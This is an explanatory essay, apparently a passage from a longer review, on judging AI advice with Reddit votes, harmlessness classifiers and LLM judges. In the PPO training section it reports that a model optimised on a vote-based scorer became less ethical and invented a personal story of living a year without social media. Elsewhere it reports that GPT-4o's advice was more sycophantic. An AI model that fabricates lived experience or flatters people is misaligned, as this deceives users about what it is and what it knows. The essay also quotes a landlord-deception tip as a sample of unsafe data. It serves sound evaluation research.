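More recent studies suggest that training on votes can help much more than it did here. In *VASTU*, Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026) asked models to tell highly voted Reddit comments from ordinary ones in 15 communities. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. In three advice forums, covering personal finance, legal problems and home repairs, GPT-4o scored 0.58 and the newer GPT-5-mini scored 0.54. A model with only 4 billion parameters scored 0.68 after training on votes, and the best vote-trained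 model scored 0.74.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the GPT models, because they could only answer "high" or "low", and a model that gives graded probabilities can do better on this scale. Neither GPT model is current, and the comments date from 2016 and 2017. Still, GPT-5-mini's lower score suggests that a more capable model isn't automatically better at predicting what a particular forum likes.

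What a model learns from votes can also go out of date quickly. In *PrefPalette* (Li, Sclar and colleagues, 2025), a model trained on vote data from 2022 picked the more popular of two comments 84.9% of the time on average across 45 Reddit communities, against 57.9% for GPT-4o. The vote-trained model's accuracy fell to 69.3% on comments from January 2023. Either the communities' tastes had shifted, or part of the earlier accuracy came from having learned which topics people discussed in 2022. Either way, anyone using such a model to score advice would have to keep retraining it and checking it on new threads.

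### A separate score for harmlessness

The helpfulness scorer was trained on votes from both forums, so it doesn't penalize advice for being unethical. Kim and colleagues therefore added a separate score for harmlessness. A classifier labels each of a chatbot's replies safe or unsafe, and the score is the share labeled safe.

The classifier comes from *LifeTox* (Kim, Koo and colleagues, 2023), an earlier project by largely the same team. It was trained on 87,510 pairs of questions and replies, with all 66,260 from LifeProTips labeled safe and all 21,250 from UnethicalLifeProTips labeled unsafe. For most replies, the labels rely only on the forums' rules, which moderators enforce by removing unethical tips from LifeProTips and ethical tips from UnethicalLifeProTips. To check the labels, the researchers had three paid raters judge each of 100 samples, and the raters agreed with the forum label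 87% of the time.

A typical unsafe reply advises a tenant whose landlord keeps walking in without notice. It suggests putting a cheap, fragile antique by the door so that the landlord breaks it, then claiming that it held a relative's ashes and asking for a month's free rent. A filter for bad language would miss this reply because it contains no threats or insults. Some replies are unsafe only in the context of the question. For example, saying that a particular shop copies keys is harmless unless the asker wants to copy a key marked "do not duplicate".

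The smallest LifeTox classifier scored 96.5 out of 100 on new replies from the same two forums, but averaged only 62.6 on other safety tests, which consist mostly of machine-written answers to provocative questions. (The measure, macro F1, balances performance on safe and unsafe replies.) A larger version with 13 billion parameters did better on those tests and beat GPT-3.5. Human raters matched the forum labels only 87% of the time, so the small classifier's 96.5 looks suspiciously high, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable. The classifier may partly have learned to recognize how each forum's members write, which would be of little use for judging a chatbot.

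"Unsafe" in this score also has a narrow meaning, which is advice to deceive, cheat or break rules, usually at someone else's expense. It largely excludes honest advice that would hurt the asker, such as telling someone with no savings to give up their job. Reply C, which proposes remote work to a person who has ruled it out, would presumably count as safe.

### Training models on the votes

Kim and colleagues first scored a range of models without further training. Larger models generally gave more helpful advice by the vote-trained score, and the largest, from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 families, ranked above half of the human replies. The 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 was the safest. All of these models are now several generations old, so their rankings are only of historical interest. The training experiments are more useful because they show what happens when developers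 optimize for forum votes.

The researchers trained Llama 2 and Mistral, another small open model, in three ways:

- **Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** teaches a model to imitate the forum's replies.
- **Proximal policy optimization (PPO)** starts from the fine-tuned model. The model writes its own replies, the vote-trained scorer grades them, and training makes highly graded replies more likely.
- **Direct preference optimization (DPO)** also starts from the fine-tuned model but uses no scorer. It takes human replies to the same question and makes the better-voted ones more likely relative to the others.

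SFT raised the models' helpfulness, as measured by the vote-trained score, but lowered their harmlessness. PPO raised helpfulness further and lowered harmlessness again, while DPO raised helpfulness less than PPO did but recovered most of the lost harmlessness. Kim and colleagues repeated the training of Llama 2 with different amounts of unethical advice to find out how much that advice contributed. Before any of this training, Llama 2 had a harmlessness score of 0.78.

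| Unethical share of training advice | After SFT | After SFT and DPO | After SFT and PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| 5% | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| 10% | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| 14% (the AdvisorQA mix) | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.63 |

With only LifeProTips advice, all three methods made Llama 2 safer. With one unethical example in seven, SFT alone lowered the share of safe replies from 78% to 66%. PPO made the model less safe than SFT alone did in every row, including the first. This is as expected, because under PPO the model tries many kinds of reply and keeps those that score well, and the scorer gives no credit for ethics. DPO stays closer to the human replies, most of which are ethical, so it pulled the model back toward them.

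The two methods also produced different kinds of advice. When asked how to spend less time on a phone, the DPO model returned a numbered list of standard tips, such as setting times for checking it. The PPO model wrote like a forum member and described going a full year without social media. The story is friendly and persuasive, but it is false because a language model can't have had that experience. Neither score would detect this, since the vote-trained scorer learned from people who could truthfully tell such stories, and the harmlessness classifier checks for unethical suggestions.

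Whether PPO or DPO gives better advice depends on the judge. PPO got the higher score from the vote-trained scorer, but it had been trained on that scorer, so its lead is weak evidence of better advice. Kim and colleagues therefore took 100 replies from the test set and had both GPT-4-Turbo and human raters compare the PPO and DPO models with the models that were only fine-tuned. The human raters saw about the same improvement from both methods, while GPT-4-Turbo clearly preferred DPO.

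Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-4-Turbo's preferences. In a separate survey of cases where GPT-4-Turbo and the vote-trained scorer disagreed, GPT-4-Turbo tended to favor ethical and clearly written advice, while the scorer tended to favor empathetic, practical and creative advice. PPO had made the models less ethical, and DPO had made them more ethical. The numbered lists may also have helped, if GPT-4-Turbo rated them as clearer. The experiment can't separate these two explanations. It also can't show that humans had no preference, because 100 comparisons could easily miss a difference of several points.

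A developer using only one of these judges would have reached a conclusion that depended on the choice of judge. The vote-trained scorer rated PPO higher, GPT-4-Turbo rated DPO higher, and the human raters had the two tied. All three were supposed to measure helpfulness. Reporting ethics and style separately would have made it easier to see which qualities they rated differently.

### The sums that AdvisorQA keeps

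AdvisorQA partly undoes one of the four sums in an aggregate score, the sum over qualities, by reporting helpfulness and harmlessness separately. A chatbot therefore can't make up for unethical advice by being popular. This mattered in the training experiments, where helpfulness alone would have made PPO look like an unqualified success. But the helpfulness score still combines every other quality of the advice. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and call for fine-grained metrics that describe helpfulness from several viewpoints.

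AdvisorQA still adds up votes from different people to produce one ranking of replies per thread, regardless of who voted or how much they agreed. Its training set combines two communities with opposite rules about ethics. Other researchers have tried keeping communities separate, for instance with ComPO, a training method that accounts for which community cast the votes. In AdvisorQA, we can't tell from a reply's votes whether the person who asked the question liked it.

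AdvisorQA also averages its main results over all its topics, which range from awkward conversations to travel and careers. Zellers and colleagues divided their results by topic and found the models of 2020 especially weak on legal advice, although the margins of error were wide with only 200 posts. AdvisorQA has five times as many test questions, so a breakdown by topic would be feasible with the existing data.

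The sum over time can't be undone in the same way, because the data cover only one moment. People vote on a reply when they read it, before the asker has had much chance to try it. The 68 votes for the loud alarm clock show how many readers thought it was a good idea, but the dataset doesn't record whether the asker later began waking up on time.

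## Do votes measure how helpful advice is?

AdvisorQA and TuringAdvice both treat a reply's votes as a sign of how helpful it is. For the top-voted reply to be the most helpful one, and a fair standard for judging a chatbot, five things would have to be at least roughly true:

1. Voters read the replies and compare them.
2. They vote for the reply that would help, and not for the funniest one or the one they agree with.
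3. Early votes and a reply's place on the page don't settle the order.
4. Voters judge advice by much the same standards as the asker.
5. The top reply is good enough to serve as a yardstick for other advice.

A vote count can still give the right order despite some failure on each point. For instance, if a few voters are careless, the others may outvote them. The damage is greater when many voters err in the same direction, because extra votes then make the wrong order look more certain.

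### Reading and comparing

People often vote on posts they haven't opened. Glenski, Pennycuff and Weninger (2017), in *Consumers and Curators*, recorded the clicks of 309 volunteers on Reddit for a year. The volunteers voted on 41,540 posts, and in 73% of cases they had opened neither the post nor its comments.

That finding is about posts, but advice appears in the comments. Someone who votes on a reply has normally opened the thread and can see the reply, so they have probably read at least part of it. It's less clear whether they have read the other replies, since Reddit users vote on each reply separately and can upvote the first good suggestion and leave.

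Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues (2016), in *The Myopia of Crowds*, looked for signs of such shortcuts in 250 communities on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They tested which features of an answer best predicted whether people voted for it. The strongest predictors were the answer's place on the page and its share of all the words written in reply to the question. The author's reputation, the readability of the text and the number of links were weak predictors.

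Stack Exchange voters relied more on an answer's position and length as the number of answers grew, perhaps because people stop reading when there is a lot to read. It may also be that longer answers are better, or that people who vote late are less careful. Questions on Stack Exchange had only about three answers on average, while AdvisorQA's threads have nearly nine. If advice voters behave the same way, they have more reason to take shortcuts.

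Kim and colleagues defend AdvisorQA's votes by comparing them with the judgments of ten human raters. When asked which of two replies was more helpful, the raters chose the top-voted reply over the runner-up 67% of the time. The researchers point out that this is close to the average vote ratio of 71 to 32, which gives the top reply 69% of the two replies' votes. They take this to mean that the raters divided in about the same way as the forum. The comparison assumes that voters weighed one reply against another.

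Voters could upvote both of those replies, neither, or one without seeing the other. The totals therefore depend on how many people saw each reply, which nobody outside Reddit knows. Suppose 100 people read the top reply and 71 upvoted it, while 45 read the runner-up and 32 upvoted it. The top reply would have more than twice as many upvotes, even though about 71% of readers upvoted each.

The 67% is also ambiguous. It could mean that in each thread, two-thirds of people prefer the top reply, or that everybody prefers the top reply in a third of the threads and picks at random in the rest.

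Vote ratios also match raters' preferences less well when comparing the first and last replies. The seven or so replies from third place down share about 60 votes, so the last one probably averages fewer than nine. Based on the vote ratio, at least 89% of raters should then prefer the top reply, but only 83% did.

The ratings are more convincing without the ratio. People who took no part in the voting preferred the most popular reply to the least popular one five times in six, so they and the voters must have been responding to some of the same things in the text.

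### What an upvote means

Kim and colleagues also argue that LifeProTips members use upvotes to mark helpful tips, and that with so many votes, those given for other reasons matter little. But more votes only reduce random errors. If one voter in ten always upvotes a joke, the joke has the same proportional advantage whether ten people vote or a thousand.

The reply that got 68 votes recommended a loud alarm clock and joked that the neighbors might call the police. It was clearly the most practical suggestion in the thread, and the joke may not have affected the votes, but the vote total doesn't show whether it did. Kim and colleagues describe the upvotes in this thread as a measure of how many users agree, and then use agreement as a proxy for helpfulness.

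Readers with a strong conviction can upvote advice because they agree with it, even if it doesn't help the asker. Someone who believes that family comes first may upvote any reply that tells the asker to turn down a job far from home, without considering whether the asker can afford to. An upvote also means different things on different forums. On UnethicalLifeProTips, for example, members upvote clever ways to deceive people.

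Votes seem to carry some information about helpfulness, since human raters saw an improvement when Kim and colleagues trained models to favor higher-voted replies. That would be surprising if people voted mostly for jokes or opinions they shared, unless the raters also favored such replies. However, none of the raters had asked for the advice themselves.

### Early votes and position

A single early vote can change a comment's final score. *Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, *Science*, 2013) describes an experiment on a news site similar to Reddit. The researchers randomly gave new comments a fake upvote, a fake downvote or no vote. The experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months, according to MIT News. A fake upvote made the next reader 32% more likely to upvote the comment and raised final scores by 25% on average. Because the fake votes were random, better writing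 can't explain the difference.

Fake downvotes had no such lasting effect. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that some readers followed the downvotes while others corrected them, and the two responses canceled out.

A 25% boost would not change the typical result in AdvisorQA, because it would lift the runner-up from 32 votes to 40, still far short of the top answer's 71. It could easily reverse a close result, though, and close results count as much as clear ones in training AdvisorQA's scoring model.

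Reddit itself may work differently. In *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) ran a similar experiment on 96,486 Reddit comments. A fake upvote did not significantly raise the average final score, but a fake downvote cut it by 37.4%.

Glenski and Weninger attribute the contrast to how the two sites display comments. The site in the *Science* experiment listed them by date, whereas Reddit ranks them by votes and shows only the top 200 unless a reader asks for more. In a busy thread, one downvote can push a new comment out of sight. A thread with nine replies shows them all, so the effect on advice there is probably smaller.

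An answer's position seems to matter more than a stray vote. In *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems*, Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman (2019) asked paid workers to pick the best answers to questions about English. For one group, they gave each answer a random score and sorted the answers by score. When there were eight answers, the top four received 68% of the choices. The scores had no detectable effect beyond changing the order.

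The same researchers checked this on real votes, using a rule change at Stack Exchange. Until August 2009, the site listed tied answers oldest first, and afterward it shuffled them. An older answer was up to 30% more likely to win a vote when it always came first than when the order was random. With 15 answers on the page, for example, its chance was roughly 45% instead of 35%.

This bias grows on any site that sorts by votes, because replies with more votes are placed higher, where they get still more. Kim and colleagues acknowledge a first-mover advantage: early replies collect votes that later ones never get a chance to win.

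They treat the advantage of replying early mainly as noise at the bottom of the thread and consider the top places much more reliable. But if a good reply ranks near the bottom because it arrived late, another reply ranks higher than it otherwise would. The advantage can therefore distort the top of the ranking too.

Stanford's Human Preferences dataset, which contains 385,000 comparisons between Reddit comments, partly corrects for the timing of comments. It counts a comment as preferred only if it came after the other comment and still scored higher. Kim and colleagues don't describe such a filter for AdvisorQA.

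The filter discards every pair in which the earlier comment really was better, and it doesn't make the size of the gap in votes meaningful. In the online discussion *Is sorting method considered during data collection?*, the dataset's creator says that the direction of the preference is valid but that early voters still have more influence than later ones.

Luck only partly determines how many votes something gets. Muchnik and colleagues measured the effect of a vote given without regard to merit, but most votes aren't given that way. Stoddard (2015), in *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators*, estimated how many votes articles on Reddit and the technology site Hacker News would have received if equal numbers of people had seen each one without bias. Actual popularity matched these estimates better than earlier research had suggested.

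This result is of limited use for advice benchmarks, for two reasons. First, Stoddard measures quality by what voters would have liked under fair conditions, which isn't necessarily what would help anyone. Second, articles can be resubmitted, but a good reply that arrives late in an advice thread usually gets no second chance. *The anatomy of Reddit* (2018) reports that Reddit users overlooked 52% of the site's most popular links the first time somebody submitted them.

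Benchmark designers who collect their own votes could avoid much of the problem by hiding the scores and shuffling the replies for each voter. After averaging over positions, the researchers in the 2019 experiment found that answers popular in a list of two also tended to be popular in a list of eight. This suggests that voters respond to the text when position can't systematically favor one answer.

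### Voters and askers

Stack Exchange records both how people vote on answers and which answer the asker accepts. In the 250 communities that Burghardt and colleagues studied, the correlation between an answer's vote score and its acceptance was weak, at 0.1 to 0.2. Some of that correlation may come from voters copying the asker, since they became more likely to choose an answer once the asker had accepted it.

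The figure may overstate the disagreement. Popular questions attract many more votes than obscure ones, so a rejected answer to a popular question can outscore an accepted answer to an obscure one. This would lower the correlation even if askers usually accepted the top answer in their own thread.

A low correlation also doesn't show that the voters were wrong. Askers relied on position and length even more than voters did. Burghardt and colleagues suggest that voters may be the better judges, because Stack Exchange lets people vote only after they have earned some reputation on the site.

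That argument is reasonable for a programming question, where an experienced reader may know better than the asker whether a fix will work. It is weaker for subjective advice. Readers may know more than the asker about negotiating with an employer, but they can't know better than the asker how much the asker values living near their mother. Stack Exchange removes questions that are too subjective, so its data can't show how often voters and askers disagree about answers to those questions. Voters also disagree with one another, and a majority can outvote readers whose values are closer to the asker's.

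### The top reply as a yardstick

Kumar and colleagues provide the most direct test of the top-voted reply. Their raters preferred advice from GPT-4o and GPT-5 to human replies on a self-discipline forum. The researchers drew 50 posts at random from 300 popular ones and told both models to write like ordinary Reddit commenters. The second human reply for each post was at the 90th percentile, meaning it had more votes than about nine-tenths of the replies in its thread.

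Each of the 161 raters read two posts and judged all four replies to each by rating six statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Five described good qualities: the reply was likely to be effective, was clear and thorough, was supportive and respectful, suited the person's situation, and came from a source the rater would ask again. The sixth was that the reply seemed more focused on pleasing the person than on giving objective guidance, so a high score on it is bad.

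The raters then ranked the four replies twice, first by overall effectiveness and then by long-term benefit. For the second ranking, they imagined the person following each piece of advice for a few months.

Kumar and colleagues found that the top-voted replies did better than the 90th-percentile replies on all six qualities. This is good evidence that votes measure how helpful advice is, because the raters judged blind and the 90th-percentile replies were also well liked.

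The result for sycophancy needs some caution, because Kumar and colleagues may have counted a higher score on the sycophancy statement as better when it is worse. They say that the models' replies were also better than the human ones on every quality, but their appendix describes GPT-4o's replies as more sycophantic than the top-voted ones.

The researchers' repeat of the test on 20 posts from November 2025 shows how large the gaps can be:

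| Average rating, 1 to 7 | 90th-percentile reply | Top-voted reply | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely to be effective | 4.07 | 4.73 | 5.98 |
| Clear and thorough | 3.70 | 4.62 | 6.35 |
| Supportive and respectful | 4.37 | 5.03 | 6.57 |
| Suited to the person | 4.20 | 5.00 | 5.92 |
| Would ask this source again | 3.80 | 4.67 | 6.33 |
| Pleasing more than objective (high is bad) | 3.28 | 3.45 | 5.03 |

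The three researchers who gave these ratings already knew the main study's results, which may have inflated the gaps. Even so, the top-voted replies scored only 4.73 for effectiveness, a little above the neutral midpoint of 4. On all five good qualities, GPT-4o outscored the top-voted replies by more than the top-voted replies outscored the 90th-percentile replies.

Advice can therefore be better than the top-voted reply. In the main study, the models' lead over the human replies was wider for long-term benefit than for overall effectiveness. However, the long-term ranking is based only on strangers' predictions, because nobody in the study followed the advice.

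Length and polish probably explain part of the models' lead. Across 25 of the posts, Kumar and colleagues found that the top-voted replies averaged 113 words and GPT-4o's averaged 191. In one of these posts, a 31-year-old with no job and few friends, whose one steady habit was fitness, asked how to fix his life. The top-voted reply was a single sentence suggesting that he become a fitness instructor. GPT-4o wrote five numbered steps, one of which included the same idea. GPT-4o's reply is more thorough, but the single sentence might be just as useful to someone who can manage only one step.

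In a second study, a language model revised the human and GPT-4o replies to these 25 posts, and 49 new raters compared the results. The top-voted replies that the model had revised on its own ranked first for overall effectiveness, ahead of GPT-4o's revised replies, which ranked first for long-term benefit. Many top-voted replies may therefore have contained a good idea that their writers hadn't developed. But the revised versions averaged 317 words, nearly three times the original length, so the model must also have added a lot of its own material.

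The top-voted replies also varied widely in length. The standard deviation was 106 words, almost as large as the average, so some were a line long and others ran to several paragraphs. Beating the top reply is much easier in some threads than in others, but a win rate counts every win equally.

### GPT-4o against GPT-5

Kumar and colleagues also conclude that GPT-4o gives better advice than GPT-5, which would mean that a model can improve on general benchmarks while getting worse at advice. Their rankings don't fully support the claim in their summary that GPT-4o beat GPT-5 on everything except sycophancy.

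For overall effectiveness, the test comparing the two models gave t = −0.46, and the negative sign suggests that GPT-5 was very slightly ahead. If the models were equally good, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 65% of the time. GPT-4o ranked higher for long-term benefit (t = 1.78), but chance would produce a difference that large about 8% of the time. Neither result meets the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Kumar and colleagues say so in their results, but they later write that raters preferred GPT-4o for the long term.

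The remaining evidence comes from ratings of separate qualities, where the paper describes GPT-4o's lead as slight. Its significance tests cover several qualities without adjusting for the number of tests. With six independent tests at the 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%.

The real chance is probably lower, because a rater who likes a reply tends to score it well on everything. That tendency also makes five small leads in the same direction much weaker evidence than five independent leads. Kumar and colleagues had planned to leave these comparisons unadjusted and call them exploratory, which is a fair way to look for patterns but not enough to establish that one model is better.

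The researchers also set GPT-5 to low verbosity, which shortens its replies, while GPT-4o had no such setting. Raters could have marked GPT-5 down for a lack of thoroughness that a different setting would have fixed. The study still shows that GPT-5 had no clear advantage in advice under these conditions, despite its better results on general benchmarks.

### What votes can certify

Votes can show that a reply appealed to many readers of a particular forum. A large lead in votes is also reasonable evidence that most readers would find the leading reply more helpful than the other, especially if it was posted later. Votes are therefore useful for picking out promising replies and for comparing averages over hundreds of threads, provided that the voters' biases don't favor one of the systems being compared.

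A reply isn't necessarily worse because it lost narrowly, or bad because it got no votes. Reply B to the job-offer question could lose to reply A by 70 votes to 30 and still suit the asker better. Reply C could outscore them both, because votes don't show whether a reply breaks a firm requirement. Someone has to check the reply against the question to find that out.

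## Scoring the qualities of advice separately and weighing them

Votes show which reply people preferred, but not why. To find out, researchers can score each quality, such as empathy or practicality, separately. This raises three questions that are easy to confuse: which reply has more of the quality, whether more of it would be better for this asker, and how much weight it should get relative to the other qualities.

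Reply A to the job-offer question is plainly more empathetic than reply B. Two raters could agree on that, and agree that empathy is welcome here, but still prefer different replies because one of them cares more about having a plan.

Some scales measure only how much of a quality a reply has. In *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, a judge model scored advice from 1 to 5 on directness, formality, emotional expressiveness, concreteness and social attunement (attention to feelings and relationships). A 5 for formality means the advice is formal, not that it is good. The researchers didn't combine the five scores into a total.

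The answer to even this simplest question depends on how you measure kindness. The same researchers also counted words and found that telling a model to play a native speaker made it use more positive and friendly words, but the judge model scored this advice as less socially attuned. A developer who measured kindness by counting warm words would have picked the advice that the judge scored lower.

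Whether more of a quality is better can depend on the set of questions. Cao and colleagues found that the wordier of two replies was the preferred one 79% of the time in a collection labeled by AI preferences and 27% of the time in one built from benchmark questions. A fixed bonus for detail would therefore help in the first collection and hurt in the second.

### What people respond to in a friend's advice

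Communication researchers were studying the qualities of advice long before chatbots gave any. Advice response theory, developed by Bo Feng and Erina MacGeorge, divides the qualities of a piece of advice into content and politeness. Content has four parts:

- **Efficacy:** the recommended action would solve the problem.
- **Feasibility:** the person could actually do it.
- **Absence of limitations:** it has no serious drawbacks.
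- **Confirmation:** it matches what the person already planned to do.

Politeness covers showing that the adviser likes the person, treating them as capable, and leaving them free to decide. The theory also includes the adviser's expertise, trustworthiness, likeability and similarity to the person advised.

In *Testing Advice Response Theory in Interactions With Friends*, MacGeorge, Guntzviller and colleagues (2016) asked pairs of students to talk about a real problem that one of them had. A research assistant chose the most serious problem they hadn't yet discussed, and the pair talked for up to 15 minutes. Afterward, the 244 students who said they had received advice rated it on statements such as "The advice given was something I could do". These raters had the problem themselves, unlike the strangers who rated Reddit advice for Kumar and colleagues.

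The students also reported how good the advice was overall, how well it helped them cope, and whether they intended to follow it. MacGeorge and colleagues then estimated how strongly content and politeness predicted each of these results:

| | Overall quality | Coping | Intention to follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| Politeness | 0.71 | 0.51 | −0.13 |

Each number is the change in the result, in standard deviations, when content or politeness rises by one standard deviation and the other predictors stay the same. The 0.11, 0.00 and −0.13 are too close to zero to count as effects. So the weights depend on which result one is predicting. Politeness had nearly all the weight in predicting the students' ratings of quality, and content had all the weight in predicting their intentions.

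The division is probably less neat than this. Students who liked the content also tended to find the advice polite (correlation 0.73), which makes the two effects hard to separate. The simple correlations are also less extreme, at 0.42 between efficacy and overall quality and 0.51 between efficacy and intention. In addition, one of the three items used to measure overall quality was how supportive the advice was, which is close to how polite it was.

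Two scores with a correlation of 0.73 can still both be useful. If both had a reliability of 0.8, Feinberg and Wainer's equation would give a value of about 1.07, just above their threshold of 1.

In *Advice Response Theory*, Vu, Li and High (2025) combined the results of many studies and found the same general pattern. Content influenced the intention to follow advice more than it influenced rated quality or coping, while politeness influenced rated quality and coping more than intention. A benchmark fitted to quality ratings may therefore reward politeness more than one fitted to people's intention to follow advice.

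The intention to follow advice isn't an ideal target either. In the students' answers, confirmation correlated at 0.30 with this intention but only at 0.09 with rated quality. People are more willing to do what they had already planned. If someone is about to lend their savings to a brother who never repays loans, advice to go ahead scores highly on confirmation and they may well follow it, but it is probably bad.

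The other qualities of advice in the theory seem to matter outside the United States too. *Features and effects of advice in supportive interactions in two cultures* reports an experiment in which 227 Chinese and 248 American students read advice from a hypothetical friend. Both groups found the advice more effective when the friend explained why it would work and how to follow it, dealt with possible drawbacks, and was polite.

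Lu (2026), in *Advice perceptions and upvote pragmatics*, applied the theory to Reddit. He showed 180 people a post about a family conflict, followed by one of four versions of a reply. The reply included a sentence of encouragement, information about the adviser's own background, both, or neither. These additions affected how warm and competent the adviser seemed, how feasible the advice looked, and what drawbacks people saw in it.

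Some of that is reasonable, since an adviser who has been through the same thing offers some evidence that a plan can work. It could also be a halo effect, in which a general impression affects the scores for separate qualities. Either way, asking about feasibility separately doesn't guarantee that the scores measure only feasibility.

### Why AdvisorQA's judges disagreed

Kim and colleagues used a different list of seven values for AdvisorQA. It overlaps only partly with advice response theory:

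| Advice response theory | Closest value in AdvisorQA |
|---|---|
| Efficacy | Partly actionability and practicality |
| Feasibility | Actionability and practicality |
| Absence of limitations | Partly constructiveness, which includes giving pros and cons |
| Confirmation | None |
| Politeness | Partly empathy and sensitivity |
| None | Relevance |
| None | Creativity |
| None | Readability and clarity |
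| None | Ethics |

The most important quality missing from AdvisorQA's list is efficacy. A plan can be realistic and easy to carry out but do nothing for the problem. For example, drinking water before bed is easy, but it won't help someone who sleeps through a full bladder as well as alarms. Advice response theory omits harm to other people because it describes what makes the person advised respond well. Neither list has a separate item for firm requirements, so a scorer would have to mark reply C's suggestion of remote work as infeasible or irrelevant.

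Kim and colleagues used their seven values to find out why GPT-4 and their vote-trained scoring model disagreed. They took 300 pairs of replies on which the two had made different choices. GPT-4 had picked the reply with more votes in some pairs, and the vote-trained model had done so in the rest. Annotators saw which reply had more votes and chose the value that best explained why it was better.

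The reasons more often involved ethics, readability and constructiveness when GPT-4 had picked the winner, and empathy, actionability and creativity when the vote-trained model had. Kim and colleagues concluded that the two judges prioritize different values.

This reading is plausible, but the survey didn't measure how much weight either judge gave to each value. The annotators supplied the reasons, and nobody knows whether those reasons match what led GPT-4 or the vote-trained model to its choice. The annotators already knew which reply had won, so they had to look for something good about it and didn't have to check whether the losing reply was just as empathetic or clear.

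The results also depend on how the replies differed. Suppose annotators give ethics and empathy equal weight, but the two replies in most pairs are equally ethical. They will name empathy more often because it is the only difference they can see. Since they could choose only one value, a quality that helped a little in every case might never be chosen.

Another problem is that the survey captured a judge's preferences only when the judge picked the reply voters preferred. If GPT-4 picked a clearly written reply that voters disliked, annotators explained what was good about the other reply, which the vote-trained model had picked. The survey would therefore miss GPT-4's preference for clarity when it was strong enough to cause a mistake.

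The survey shows that the two judges succeeded on different kinds of advice, which led Kim and colleagues to call for fine-grained metrics. But to measure how much each quality counts toward the overall choice, researchers need to compare the replies on every quality without considering which reply won, collect the overall choices separately, and then work out how the comparisons relate to those choices.

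### Estimating a judge's weights

Cao and colleagues did this in September 2026 with JudgeProfile. They gathered 50,013 pairs of replies from 17 public collections and had 21 judge models choose the better reply in each pair. In separate requests, each judge chose which reply had more of each of 87 attributes, including empathy, humor, factual accuracy and verbosity. The researchers counted an answer only if it stayed the same when they swapped the order of the two replies.

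They call the comparison of attributes "perception" and the weighing of them "prioritization". For each judge, they then looked for the weights that best predicted its overall choices from its attribute comparisons:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + w_1 d_1 + w_2 d_2 + \dots + w_{87} d_{87})}}$$

The value of d is +1 if the judge found more of an attribute in reply A, −1 if it found more in B, and 0 if it gave no consistent answer. Each w is the weight of one attribute, and b is any general lean toward A or B. The formula resembles the Bradley–Terry model, except that it calculates the difference between the two replies from separate attributes. Having more of an attribute makes a reply more likely to win if the weight is positive and less likely if it is negative. The size of the weight shows how much the attribute counts.

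The judges often agreed about attributes even when they disagreed about the winner. When two judges chose the same reply, they agreed on 91.9% of the attribute comparisons that both had answered consistently. When they chose opposite replies, they still agreed on 85.9%. (Including the two judges with severe position bias lowers the second figure to 83.6%.)

One pair of replies, A and B, offered home workouts. Eight judges preferred A and eleven preferred B. But all 19 found B more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent answer found A more insightful. The judges therefore seem to have disagreed about whether specificity or insight matters more in a workout plan.

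Cao and colleagues call this pattern "hidden consensus", but it depends heavily on leaving out inconsistent answers. When two judges chose opposite winners, both had given a consistent answer for only about 22% of the possible attribute comparisons. Counting every first answer lowers agreement from 85.9% to 69.5%. On matched sets of pairs, judges agreed no more about the attributes than about the winner (76.5% for first answers about attributes and 76.7% for overall choices).

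The average also hides large differences between attributes. This table covers all 21 judges when they chose opposite winners:

| Attribute | Agreement | Share of comparisons that both judges answered consistently |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 92.5% | 44.4% |
| Harmfulness | 91.5% | 5.0% |
| Empathy | 87.5% | 4.5% |
| Sycophancy | 84.0% | 4.2% |
| Constraint satisfaction | 70.5% | 2.9% |
| Strategy quality | 68.4% | 21.6% |
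| Factual accuracy | 64.2% | 14.8% |

The overall average counts every consistent comparison equally, so verbosity has about ten times as much influence on it as empathy. Part of the "consensus" is probably agreement about length, because judges can easily see which reply is longer, and several other attributes, such as elaboration and level of detail, are closely related to length.

The judges agreed much less on factual accuracy and the quality of the proposed strategy, which often matter more. This is partly because the comparison includes only pairs on which they reached opposite verdicts, and judges that disagree about which reply is accurate are likely to choose different winners. Across all pairs, they agreed on accuracy 83.0% of the time.

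The high agreement on empathy is encouraging for scoring advice, but it covers few comparisons. Empathy may not have been relevant to many of the replies, which included summaries and answers to factual questions. The disagreement on constraint satisfaction, the attribute closest to meeting a firm requirement, is more worrying because it means the judges aren't ready to check unaided whether a reply meets the asker's conditions.

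### How far the weights explain disagreement

The fitted weights predicted each judge's choices correctly about 82% of the time on average. They were also stable when Cao and colleagues estimated them from separate halves of the data, with reliabilities between 0.91 and 0.99.

Judges clearly weighted the attributes differently. The average correlation between two judges' weights was 0.61, whereas simulated judges with identical priorities would have reached 0.94. To check whether this came from different readings of the replies, Cao and colleagues gave every judge the majority's attribute comparisons and estimated the weights again. The average correlation was then 0.58, so the differences remained. For example, Google's Gemma-3-27B gave more weight to empathy than to a correct final answer, while the newer Gemma-4-31B gave the most weight to following instructions.

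In another test, when two judges shared at least 20 consistent attribute comparisons and agreed on all of them, they still chose different winners 14.5% of the time, compared with 21.8% when they disagreed on at least one attribute. Differences in how the judges weighted the attributes could explain these conflicts, but so could random error or a quality missing from the comparisons. When Cao and colleagues required 40 shared comparisons, disagreement about the winner fell to 7.5%, although this also changed which pairs they examined.

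Cao and colleagues also tried replacing one judge's weights or attribute comparisons with another's. Using another judge's weights reduced the accuracy of the predictions from 82.2% to 79.9%, while using another judge's attribute comparisons reduced it to 73.9%. They warn that the swaps aren't equal in size, because the first replaces 87 numbers and the second replaces a whole table of judgments. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that judges see the same qualities and only weigh them differently.

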